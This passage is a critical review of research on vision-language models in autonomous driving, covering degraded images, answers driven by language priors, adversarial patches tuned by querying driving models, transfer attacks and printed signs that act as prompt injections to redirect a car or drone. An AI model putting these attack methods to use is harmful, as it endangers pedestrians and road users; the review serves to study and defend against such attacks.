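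"Weak and inconsistent" is therefore a fair description, but the cause may lie more in the language measures than in segmentation. Both kinds of model worked separately from the same pictures, so the VLMs never received the segmentation output. Ten averages from a small sample, some near their maximum, would correlate poorly with most measures. Pooling the kinds of damage also hides a pattern. With blur alone, mIoU went from 77% to 73%, 59% and 43%, while Qwen2-VL's omission rate went from 72% to 68%, 76% and 86%. Segmentation could be a reasonable warning sign for blur but useless for darkness.

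The answers may never have depended much on the picture, which would also explain why scores change so little or so erratically when it is degraded.

### Plausible answers with no picture at all

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested that possibility with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. Twelve models answered with clean images, with images damaged in fifteen ways (including rain, fog, an obstacle on the lens and a failed camera), and with completely black images. GPT-3.5, an older language model, marked the answers against written rubrics. The researchers also counted correct choices on the multiple-choice questions.

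The models are now outdated, but the results show a weakness that a test of any model could have. GPT-4o's score for planning answers was 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. The next table shows accuracy on three-option multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
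| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images and clearly lower on the damaged ones, so the damage did remove useful information. The bottom three models also lost accuracy without a picture, as one would hope, but the top four did about as well without a picture as with one.

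A language prior can produce this result. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model would weigh its answers as

p(answer | image, question) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(image | answer, question).

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the picture. Suppose that a model expects a car in the middle of the view to be going ahead with probability 80%, turning left with 10% and turning right with 10%. If a clear picture is 20 times more likely when the car is turning left than when it is doing either of the other two, multiplying gives weights of 0.8, 2 and 0.1, and the probability of "turning left" rises to 69%. If blur cuts the factor of 20 to 2, the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and "going ahead" is the most probable answer at 73%. In a black image the second factor is the same for every answer, so only the prior remains, but the model will write as fluent a sentence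 as in the other two cases.

In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a model had to say how an object was moving, given its position in the image. Without seeing the image, the model inferred that the position was near the centre, so the object was probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead. It could make a reasonable guess from the question alone. Planning questions are even easier to answer without an image, because advice to keep a safe distance suits almost any street.

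Unbalanced test sets can hide such guessing. In the question set that DriveBench draws on, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move, so a model could get that score by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions they selected, but apparently not completely. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of damage, and its 50% accuracy implies that this was correct for about half of the questions on moving objects. GPT-4o scored 59% with a clear view, only nine points higher.

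The models sometimes recognised the damage. When Xie and colleagues named it in the question, for example by mentioning a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by between 4 and 14 points. The answers became more hesitant, and some models now replied that they could not tell how an object was moving because the camera had failed. As in Cheng and Li's test, the marking counted this as a decline. LLaVA-1.5 is more worrying because its larger version identified the type of motion blur in 80% of questions when asked directly, yet the damage made no difference to its answers about traffic.

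A test can guard against this by including black images as a control, and by scoring whether an explanation fits the picture separately from whether the choice is right. Zheng and colleagues score them separately in a framework for seven open models. They apply twenty kinds of disturbance, including occlusion, to scenes from *Impromptu VLA* (2025), a dataset of driving on unstructured roads, where a model can rely less on what usually happens in city traffic.

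### Real bad weather and extra sensors

Most of these tests used software to damage the images. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings from real rain, sleet, snow and fog, with lidar and radar as well as a camera. Because most VLMs accept only images, they drew the lidar and radar readings as pictures seen from above. They then wrote roughly 13,000 multiple-choice test questions. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alpamayo 1.5.

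| Question type | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well can a given sensor observe this object? | 43.6% | 54.5% | 12.2% |
| Which object or area is risky? | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| Is this path safe? | 54.5% | 72.3% | 42.5% |
| What cautious action fits? | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead calls for some caution because Yan and colleagues used that model to refine the labels and questions, although people checked the results afterwards. Alpamayo 1.5's 12% is so low that the question format may have contributed, since the model was built to drive.

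Yan and colleagues conclude from the last row that models can recognise that caution is needed without identifying exactly what is dangerous. The language prior is a simpler explanation. "Slow down" is nearly always a sensible answer to questions about bad weather, so a model could choose it without looking at the scene. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, scored between 93.6% and 94.7% on these questions with each of the five sensor combinations tested. A test with black images would have shown whether the models were relying on what they saw.

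Adding lidar and radar to the camera helped a little. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score by 4.5 points on spatial questions and by 1.6 on questions about risk and decisions. Two driving models gained less than 2 points on either. These small gains are weak evidence against using lidar and radar in a car, because the models received the sensor readings as drawings, whereas a system like Waymo's has an encoder built to combine the sensors.

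The effect of the weather is also less clear than Yan and colleagues suggest. They write that most models judge an object's visibility best in normal conditions, but in their table, seven of the eleven ready-made models did best in some kind of bad weather. GPT-5 scored 54% in sleet and 40% in normal weather. If one label is more common in sleet, a model that often gives that label would score well there without judging visibility any better.

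Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the benchmark's questions about whether a path was safe rose from 52% to 99% after training on similar questions, first in normal weather and then in bad weather. On DriveBench, the same model gained at most 2.4 points in any combination of task and weather. DriveBench uses different questions and provides only camera images, but the small gain suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the first benchmark.

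A model that chooses "slow down" from a list may also fail to brake. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) edits obstacles into the path of driving models and checks whether their planned trajectories change. With training by imitation alone, an unfamiliar kind of object reduced the average speed at contact by only 0.2 km/h. Further training on edited scenes increased the reduction to 8.7 km/h, and lowered the average contact speed in real scenes from 21.4 to 14.3 km/h. ReCogDrive, a VLA that picked the cautious option in 96% of Yan and colleagues' questions, learned to brake in these tests when only the part that produces its actions was retrained. The researchers infer that its VLM already registered whether the way was blocked. If so, the model perceived the scene adequately but did not act on what it perceived, and questions about the image would not reveal that fault.

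### Visible scenes that allow more than one reading

A model can also make mistakes when everything in the scene is clearly visible. For example, a driver approaching a wide junction may see four traffic lights in different states and has to know which one applies to their lane. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, tested this with VLADBench, a set of 12,000 questions on about 5,000 scenes. One group of questions covers which light or sign applies to which lane, and how neighbouring signs relate to each other.

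GPT-4o scored 41.3 out of 100 on this group and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 40.1. On questions about recognising and reading lights, signs and road markings, they scored 69.1 and 70.8. The gap is only approximate because the scores include more than accuracy. Following the answer format contributes up to 20 points, and accuracy counts for half of the score on the relation questions but 80% on most others. The gap still points to difficulty in connecting a sign with the piece of road it governs.

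For lights and lanes, Li and colleagues also gave the models part of the answer by describing in writing what each light showed and what kind of lane each one was. Performance improved by 10%, but accuracy stayed at around 60%. A model given the colour of each light can still apply the wrong light to the car, which is as dangerous as misreading the colour. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

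VLADBench covers only part of the problem of ambiguity, because every question has one correct answer that a careful annotator could find, as multiple-choice marking requires. Xie and colleagues went further and removed images from DriveBench when the right reading depended on earlier frames, a faint turn signal or a partly hidden vehicle, so that these cases would not distort the averages. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes many of the scenes where a driver would hesitate. Contradictory signs at roadworks may have several defensible readings, and so may a junction whose lights have gone dark, which robotaxis have met on real roads. A useful test of such scenes would have to accept more than one answer and give credit for slowing down until the next frame shows which reading is right.

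## Stickers and patches: one experiment in which the models held up and one in which they failed

Tests with mud, darkness and random rectangles don't show how a model would cope with damage an attacker has chosen. Two studies of such attacks from Clemson University in South Carolina seem to have opposite results. In *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) reported that VLMs resist attacks far better than the specialised networks that cars have traditionally used. Nine months later, Fernandez and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, found that patches on advertising panels made three driving VLMs recommend a dangerous action in about three quarters of frames.

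### Attacks borrowed from other networks

MohajerAnsari and colleagues fine-tuned six open VLMs on three tasks. In the first, a model named the traffic sign in a photograph from a German benchmark. In the second, it chose whether to steer straight, left or right, given a driver's view from CARLA, an open driving simulator. In the third, it decided whether a simulated scene contained a car and gave the coordinates of a box around it. For comparison, they trained specialised networks on the same images, using versions of YOLOv5, a widely used recognition network, for signs and vehicles, and the lane detector CLRerNet for steering. The VLMs named between 1% and 31% of the signs correctly before fine-tuning and between 88% and 99% after it.

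The researchers then used three attacks from earlier work: a shadow cast on a sign, a patch on the road that looks like dirt, and a pattern painted over a car's body. These attacks had reduced the accuracy of the networks they were designed for to 1.8% for a sign classifier, 2.5% for the lane centring in OpenPilot (an open driver-assistance system) and 2.5% for the vehicle detector YOLOv3.

The next table compares accuracy on clean and attacked images. The VLM columns are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's individual results.

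| Task | Specialised network, clean | Specialised network, attacked | VLMs, clean | VLMs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming signs | 94.9% | 55.8% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| Choosing a steering direction | 90.9% | 50.5% | 95.3% | 87.5% |
| Detecting vehicles | 97.0% | 62.3% | 95.2% | 89.8% |

The specialised networks lost 38 points on average and the VLMs lost 8.7, slightly more than the "less than 8%" in the paper's summary. One VLM, NVILA-8B, lost less than half a point on steering and vehicle detection. Its score on attacked signs is less certain, because it is 98% in the introduction and 86% in the results table. A single VLM trained on all three tasks did about as well as three separate ones and needed a third of the storage.

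The researchers suggest running such a model beside a car's existing vision software, so that the planner receives both outputs. Earlier models were too slow for this. LLaVA-7B, from 2023, took 851 milliseconds per image, while NVILA took 80. Both times come from a data-centre processor, which is more powerful than the hardware in most cars.

The study describes its attacks as "unseen", meaning that none of the models had trained on attacked images. In describing the experiment, the researchers don't name the network they used to work out the shadows, road patches and paint. Attacks that had cut their original targets' scores to about 2% left the specialised networks at 50% to 62%, which suggests that the attacks were made for other networks and only part of their effect carried over.

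If so, the comparison favoured the VLMs. The car-paint attack was designed to fool YOLOv3, which is closely related to YOLOv5, while a VLM has a different kind of encoder and very different training. An attack designed for YOLOv3 should therefore work better on YOLOv5 than on a VLM, even if the VLM would be just as easy to fool with an attack designed for it.

### Patches tuned on the driving models

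Fernandez and colleagues made their patches by querying a driving VLM. They put a random pattern into the scene, asked the model what the car should do, and repeatedly changed the pattern to bring the answer closer to a dangerous one. Thousands of queries produced one patch for the bus shelter beside the crosswalk and a larger one for a highway billboard. The crosswalk patch was designed to make the model advise accelerating while a pedestrian was crossing, and the highway patch to make it advise turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

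The table shows how often each model gave that advice with the patch in view, and how often its description mentioned the pedestrian or the barrier without and with the patch.

| Model | Dangerous advice, crosswalk | Dangerous advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned | Barrier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% | 88.5% → 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% | 91.2% → 58.3% |
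| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% | 87.4% → 52.1% |

Without a patch, the models gave dangerous advice in 4% to 6% of frames. The study doesn't report a test with a random pattern of the same size, which would have been an easy control to add, so any bright, unfamiliar picture beside the road might have caused some of the increase. This effect is unlikely to explain much of it, because the models failed to mention pedestrians.

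The models overlooked the hazard in only some of the frames where they gave bad advice. With the patch in view, OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of highway frames and recommended turning right in 75.6%. These figures add up to 133.9%, so it must have done both in at least 33.9% of frames. The same calculation gives at least 33.8% for LeapVAD and 27.1% for Dolphins. The mention rates come from a keyword search, which is a crude way to tell whether a model has noticed a barrier. A model that mentions a barrier and still advises turning towards it has much the same fault as the driving models in *ReactBench-AD* that registered an obstacle without braking.

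The errors also lasted for several frames. Fernandez and colleagues sampled frames half a second apart and found that the longest unbroken run of dangerous advice averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and the scene. They conclude that a car that waited for three to five frames to agree would still have been misled. However, the highway runs look slightly too long. At 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, which is enough time for seven frames, yet the paper reports eight to twelve frames per trial and an average longest run of 7.8 for LeapVAD. Runs of six or seven frames would support the same conclusion.

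### Why the two results differ

The two studies tested similar models, despite their different results. LeapVAD uses Qwen-VL-7B to interpret the scene, and the same model was one of the six in the first study, where it kept 83% accuracy on attacked signs and 89% on the other two tasks. Dolphins and LLaVA both use a version of CLIP's image encoder. These similarities make it hard to attribute the first result to VLMs being robust in general. More likely, the results differ because the first study used attacks made for other networks, while the second used patches tuned on a driving VLM.

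A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Let gᵢ be how strongly the target model's error responds to a small change dᵢ in colour value i. The error then rises by about Σ gᵢdᵢ. If no value may change by more than e, the attacker does best by changing each one by e in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which raises the error by e Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker who works on a different network has to use that network's signs. Suppose they match the target's for a share q of the values, with each value weighted by |gᵢ|. The error then rises by

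(2q − 1) × e Σ|gᵢ|.

When all the signs match, q is 1 and the attack has its full effect. When 60% match, it has a fifth of its effect, and when half match, it has none, like random noise. Patches and paint change the image too much for this approximation to be exact, but the same reasoning applies. An attack can therefore be very effective against one network and weak against another that is no more robust.

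Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They attacked Dolphins by covering simulated cars with painted textures. One texture came from RAUCA, the attack on vehicle detectors that MohajerAnsari and colleagues had also used. Kong's team designed another to disturb Dolphins' image encoder and projector. They asked the model questions about perception, prediction and planning and counted how often each texture caused it to answer wrongly.

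| Texture on the car | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAUCA, made for vehicle detectors | 18% | 40% | 14% | 24% |
| Made for Dolphins | 28% | 56% | 78% | 54% |

Some of the third texture's advantage comes from extra training for different distances and angles. Without that training, its average was 45%, still almost twice RAUCA's. The random texture served as a control, which the patch study lacked. It changed the wording of Dolphins' answers but produced no errors that the team counted as a success.

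Camouflage has an advantage over a flat patch because it covers the whole car and can work from several sides. But Kong and colleagues tested it only on rendered images, and they say it succeeds mainly when the attacker has the model's weights. Its success rate fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres. It also fell as the camera's downward angle became shallower. The shallowest angle tested was 22.5 degrees, but a camera in a following car views the vehicle ahead from almost level, where the texture might work even less well.

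Other differences between the two Clemson studies could have contributed to their results. The first fine-tuned its VLMs for narrow tasks with fixed answers, on images much like the test images, while in the second the VLMs gave open-ended driving advice. Narrow training may have made the models harder to distract. The scoring should have made the second study's attacks look weaker, though, because an attack counted as successful only if the model gave one particular dangerous answer, whereas in the first study any wrong answer counted. Tuning a patch on one of the fine-tuned VLMs would show whether narrow training protects against such attacks, but neither study tried this.

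Running a VLM beside a specialised network still makes sense against an attacker who has prepared only for the specialised network. It protects much less against an attacker who knows about the VLM, since they can download a similar one and look for a pattern that fools both models.

### Using a patch on a different model

The transfer study by Fernandez and colleagues showed that patches made for one model keep most of their effect on another. The table gives its success rates at the crosswalk, with five runs for each combination.

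| Patch made for | Used on Dolphins | Used on OmniDrive | Used on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Patches made for a different model succeeded in 58% to 72% of cases at the crosswalk and in 62% to 74% on the highway.

By the study's own definition, the transfer rate for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive at the crosswalk should be 72.1 ÷ 71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85 because it divides by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway results contain the same error. Correcting both raises the average rate from 0.815 to 0.84 at the crosswalk and from 0.833 to 0.85 on the highway.

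The correction also makes OmniDrive look the most exposed. Its average rate for incoming patches at the crosswalk rises from 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. This is evidence against the idea that OmniDrive's different image encoder protects it. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the models' vulnerability to the image encoders, but they don't explain how they separated the encoders' share from the rest.

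The team also tuned a single patch on all three models together. It succeeded in 64.3% of cases on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. At the crosswalk, it was slightly less effective against each model than the better of the two patches made for the other models. Combining the answers of several VLMs as a defence cut the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the team reports that 58% to 64% of attacks still worked.

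The two papers by Fernandez and colleagues report different results for OmniDrive. At the same crosswalk, it gave dangerous advice 71.8% of the time in the patch study and 84.4% of the time in the transfer study, which used a patch made for it. The patch study mentions querying only Dolphins during the search for a patch, so OmniDrive may have been tested with a patch tuned on another model. But in the transfer study, a patch made for Dolphins reached only 58.3% on OmniDrive, and 71.8% is about midway between that and 84.4%. Results from the two versions of the test differ so much that gaps of a few points between the three models are no basis for choosing a design.

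### False reasoning and real movement

In both of these patch studies, the models gave advice that no car acted on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, let the attacked models steer, first in a simulator and then on small robotic vehicles. They also assumed a weaker attacker, who can't query the target model and has to prepare the attack on public substitute models.

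Wang and colleagues' attack targets the whole chain of reasoning from perception through prediction to planning, because a driving model that misreads one object may still recover if the rest of the scene contradicts the mistake. GPT-4o starts from a planning error, such as driving on when the light is red, and works backwards to a prediction and a perception that would justify it. The attacker then alters the image, aiming to move CLIP's encoding of it closer to that false account, to reverse CLIP's judgement of whether the scene is safe, and to move the encoding as a whole away from that of the clean image. Removing the false account weakened the attack most, by about 20%, while removing either of the other two parts weakened it by about 14% or 15%.

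On a set of driving questions, the attack reduced Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7 and GPT-4o's from 47.6 to 33.9. An older general-purpose attack, tuned on another driving VLM, reduced the scores only to 41.5 and 45.9. Someone who tried only the older attack might have concluded, as the first Clemson study did, that VLMs are naturally robust.

Wang and colleagues also replaced CLIP with other stand-ins. The stand-in's encoder evidently doesn't have to match the target's exactly. Dolphins uses a CLIP encoder, but BLIP brought its score down to 34.7 as well, and CoCa brought it down to 35.1. The choice of stand-in still matters, and two others were much less effective, leaving the score at 39.9 and 41.5.

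The simulator test used LMDrive, a VLM-based agent that controls a car in CARLA. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations. The attack lowered the average score from 49.3 to 40.0 (19%), while the best of the ten rival attacks lowered it to 42.9. Route completion fell from 59.3% to 54.6%, which is within the variation between repeated runs, and the penalty factor worsened from 0.86 to 0.77. The damage was therefore smaller than the failure rates in the patch studies might suggest. LMDrive also performed poorly without an attack, with route completion below 60%.

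The small-vehicle test used two commercial robots, JetBot and LIMO, on a model track. Dolphins turned the camera image into a command such as "keep going straight", and a language model converted that command into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers attached printed patches to a stop sign and to another vehicle that stood in the way. Each robot drove three routes three times with the patches and three times without.

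| Vehicle | Runs completed without patches | Runs completed with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. In one attacked run, a LIMO drove straight into the patched vehicle. This is the best evidence in these studies that a printed pattern seen by a VLM through a camera can cause a collision. But the team compared the patched objects with bare ones, not with objects carrying some other printed sheet, and had tuned the patches on photographs of the same two objects on the same track. Unlike Waymo's cars, the robots had no separate layer to check the commands. Dolphins had not been trained for this task, and more than a quarter of the runs without a patch failed.

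Most of these attacks alter what a model sees in each frame, but the newest also targets the connection between frames. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack that changes driving videos in two stages, both of which need access to the digital video. The first stage alters the areas around detected objects. The second adds changes where objects move, chosen to make consecutive frames appear less alike to a stand-in model so that it loses track of how the scene develops.

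| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% |

These are success rates on 800 driving videos, where an attack counted as a success if the description after it shared less than half its wording with the description before it. Two accurate descriptions of one street can easily differ that much, so a harmless paraphrase could also count. One success did involve a real error about motion. Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but after the attack it described a car that drove forward. Describing each clean video twice would have shown how often the wording changes this much without an attack.

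It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from timing, because the second stage changes the video further, lowering its similarity to the original from 0.93 to 0.82 (1 means identical). A stronger ordinary attack might have worked as well. The second stage made no difference for Dolphins on these videos, and Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that the model's training on driving may have made it more resistant. But Wang and colleagues had listed Dolphins among the least resistant models. How robust a model appears depends heavily on the attack and on what counts as a success.

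### Commercial cars that remember a sign

Attacks in research papers usually succeed or fail one frame at a time, but a commercial car may not treat each frame separately. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tried published academic sign attacks against the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system. Most of that success did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggested.

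The team identified one likely reason, a design they call spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if later frames don't show the sign clearly. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the car in every frame from the moment the sign becomes readable.

Suppose that a sticker hides the sign in a share h of frames, that the car takes n readings on its approach, and that the readings are independent. A car that relies only on its latest reading misses the sign with probability h. A car with this kind of memory misses it only if all n readings fail, which has the probability

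hⁿ.

With h at 90% and ten readings, the chance of missing the sign falls from 90% to 35%. But the readings aren't independent, since they show the same sticker in nearly the same light. In the extreme case where the sticker fools the car in either all ten frames or none, memory doesn't help and the chance stays at 90%. Real cases lie between the two. The long runs of dangerous advice in the patch study are a reason to expect less benefit than the formula gives.

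Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a false stop sign convinces the car in a share a of frames, one success in n readings is enough, so the attack works with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

A pattern that fools the car in only 20% of frames then has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten frames. The design therefore makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a false one. For stop signs, that is probably a good trade-off, because running a real one is usually worse than braking for a false one. Sudden braking on a fast road can cause a crash too, however. A developer could require two or three readings before the car stores a sign, which would make false signs harder to plant but real ones easier to hide.

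The results show that success per frame is a poor estimate of what happens on the road, and this applies to a VLM as much as to any other network. But these cars were not known to use VLMs to read signs, so we can't tell how a VLM would have done. None of the VLM studies above tested a car that remembers signs in this way.

A similar memory would be harder to build for the crosswalk because pedestrians move. The car can calculate when it has passed a fixed sign, but if it remembered every pedestrian for the whole approach, it would stop for people who had already reached the pavement. The memory would have to expire within seconds or track where the person was probably going. Even a short memory might have helped, since Dolphins still mentioned the pedestrian in a fifth of the attacked frames and LeapVAD in almost half.

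The benefit depends on what the memory stores. LeapVAD already has a different kind of memory, a store of earlier driving situations that it uses as examples when choosing an action. It also had the longest runs of dangerous advice of the three models. Fernandez and colleagues suspect that this store is the reason, though they didn't test the model without it.

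## Printed words that the model takes as instructions

An adversarial patch is a pattern that means nothing to a person. An attacker can instead place a few ordinary words in the camera's view and rely on the model's ability to read them. Researchers call misleading text in an image a typographic attack. If the text is an instruction, it is also a prompt injection, the general term for instructions planted in material that a language model processes.

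A driving model can't ignore text, because it has to obey speed limits, lane notices and "road closed" boards. But it processes the words on a sign together with the developer's question. The image vectors can encode a sign's wording, colour and position, but not who put it up or whether that person had the right to direct traffic. A human driver infers this from the sign's design, its mounting or a worker's uniform. A model can learn the same cues, but they only change the probabilities of its next tokens, as the sign's wording also does.

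### False answers written into the scene

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, tested this attack on four open models. For each question about a traffic scene, they usually had a language model write a short false answer, which they pasted into the image. They checked how often the model still gave the answer it had given without the text. On 1,000 questions about real traffic, between 32% and 52% of answers stayed exactly the same, depending on the model. When the models had to count objects in simulated scenes, only 17% to 35% of answers stayed the same. The study has no control with harmless text, and a long answer can change its wording without becoming wrong, so the counting results are more convincing.

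Chung and colleagues also added command words to the false answers. This strengthened the attack on questions about particular objects but weakened it on counting when the text addressed several questions at once. Most of the attack's effect seems to have come from the false answers.

Pasted text also worked across models more easily than pixel changes did. In one comparison, 7% of answers survived the text, while 35% and 37% survived pixel changes prepared on two stand-in models, even though the pixel changes altered the images more. Text transfers more easily because it exploits the ability to read, which developers build into every VLM, while a pixel change transfers only if two networks share a weakness.

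These tests used digitally edited images and written questions, and the models are old. Newer models resist simple labels better. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of questions correctly on SCAM, a benchmark that puts misleading words next to objects, but 55% on a harder set for which a VLM wrote the misleading text.

### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested signs printed with commands. It assumed an attacker who can query the model and knows its standing instructions but can't see its weights. A language model proposed short phrases, and an optimiser then searched for the phrase and appearance that worked best. An earlier method, *SceneTAP* (2024), planned its text for one known image, whereas *CHAI* looked for a sign that would work from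 several views.

The driving test used DriveLM, an agent that asks a VLM a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action, such as braking or turning. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and digitally inserted the signs into recorded street scenes. An attack succeeded if the model output the command the attacker wanted. As a baseline, the researchers ran the agent eleven times on each unaltered scene and took its most common answer, rather than using a human judgement.

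The success rate on the images used in the search was 81.8% against GPT-4o and 54.7% against InternVL2.5. Press reports repeated the GPT-4o figure. The next table gives the results on new images and in a test with a small robotic car.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
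| Robotic car, first placement | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, second placement | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the DriveLM test, the sign raised the rate at which GPT-4o gave the attacker's command by 80 percentage points, but raised InternVL2.5's rate by only 18. InternVL2.5 gave that command a third of the time even without the sign, and its reported margins of error with and without the sign overlap. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to command because it reads better. If so, training a model to read real signs from further away could also make it easier to hijack.

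The robotic car had another vehicle in its way and should have stopped. The team printed the signs, photographed the scene with the car's camera in different light and from different positions, and recorded the model's commands. The percentages are therefore rates of wrong commands, not collisions. The comparison scenes had no sign, so they don't show what a sign with harmless words would have done. In a separate simulation, the model's choice did determine where a drone landed. The model chose a hazardous roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one.

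An amateur's sign might fail. In two of the paper's examples, GPT-4o ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, though changing only the colours made one of those signs work. Careful design helped but was not essential. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, phrases from the search succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4o before their appearance was tuned and 84% afterwards.

### Naming the hazard and driving on

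A written order can change a model's conclusion without changing its description of the scene, whereas the patch in the Clemson study mostly removed the pedestrian from Dolphins' description. In the robotic car test, GPT-4o reported the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. At a crosswalk in the DriveLM test, it identified the pedestrians but still chose a turn across their path.

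A monitor that only checked whether the model had noticed the pedestrians would approve both answers. Comparing the stated hazard with the chosen action could expose the contradiction, although a successful patch often leaves no such contradiction. The comparison would also require the model to write the hazard down, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

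Burbano and colleagues also tried a patch on the drone task. It covered 5.5% of the image and raised the success rate from 0% to only 10%. They tested it on a different VLM from the ones they used for the signs, so the result is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. The Clemson patches did much better on driving models.

### Which text has authority

After a flood, a resident may write a detour notice on cardboard, a road worker may hold up an improvised board, and a teenager may copy either one as a joke. All three signs can look the same to a camera, so they are ambiguous even when nobody is attacking. As with the speed limit whose first digit is hidden, a model that interprets the same pixels better still can't resolve the ambiguity.

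How much evidence a car should demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let g be the probability that a notice is genuine, D the cost of ignoring a genuine notice and H the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying has the lower expected cost when

gD > (1 − g)H.

Suppose a notice sends traffic into the opposite lane, and obeying a false one is 100 times as bad as ignoring a genuine one (an invented ratio). The car should then obey only if g is above 99%. For a notice that tells drivers to stop, the ratio may be reversed, in which case a g of just over 1% would be enough. It's therefore reasonable for a car to follow requests for caution on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence before a manoeuvre it would otherwise avoid as unsafe. The drawback is that anyone could hold up a fleet of robotaxis with a handwritten sign.

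A car could use several checks to estimate g, but each would reject some genuine notices.

| Check | False signs it could stop | Genuine signs it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sign have an official design? | Free wording on a poster or board | Handwritten detours, improvised boards |
| Is it where a sign for this lane belongs? | Words on clothing, advertisements or other vehicles | Boards held by workers or fixed to maintenance trucks |
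| Does the map agree? | A new sign that contradicts a known limit or route | Temporary signs, recent permanent changes |
| Does traffic law allow the action? | Orders to pass a red light or enter a one-way street the wrong way | An officer waving traffic through a red light |
| Are other road users following it? | A sign that every driver ignores | A sign on an empty road, or a limit that most drivers break |

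*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes a detector that works as a strict version of the first check, although it was designed to improve recognition. It recognises stop signs, yield signs and three speed limits, and passes each to the driving model as a fixed sentence. The detector therefore leaves out a prankster's wording, but it also leaves out a genuine "road closed" board. It offers little protection if the driving model can still read the original image.

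A longer list is feasible because many countries share conventions. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests whether driving software obeys 34 types of sign with mandatory rules, based on a Russian code that follows the 1968 Vienna Convention. It leaves out signs whose rules depend on the time or the type of vehicle. A forged official sign would also pass any check of this kind.

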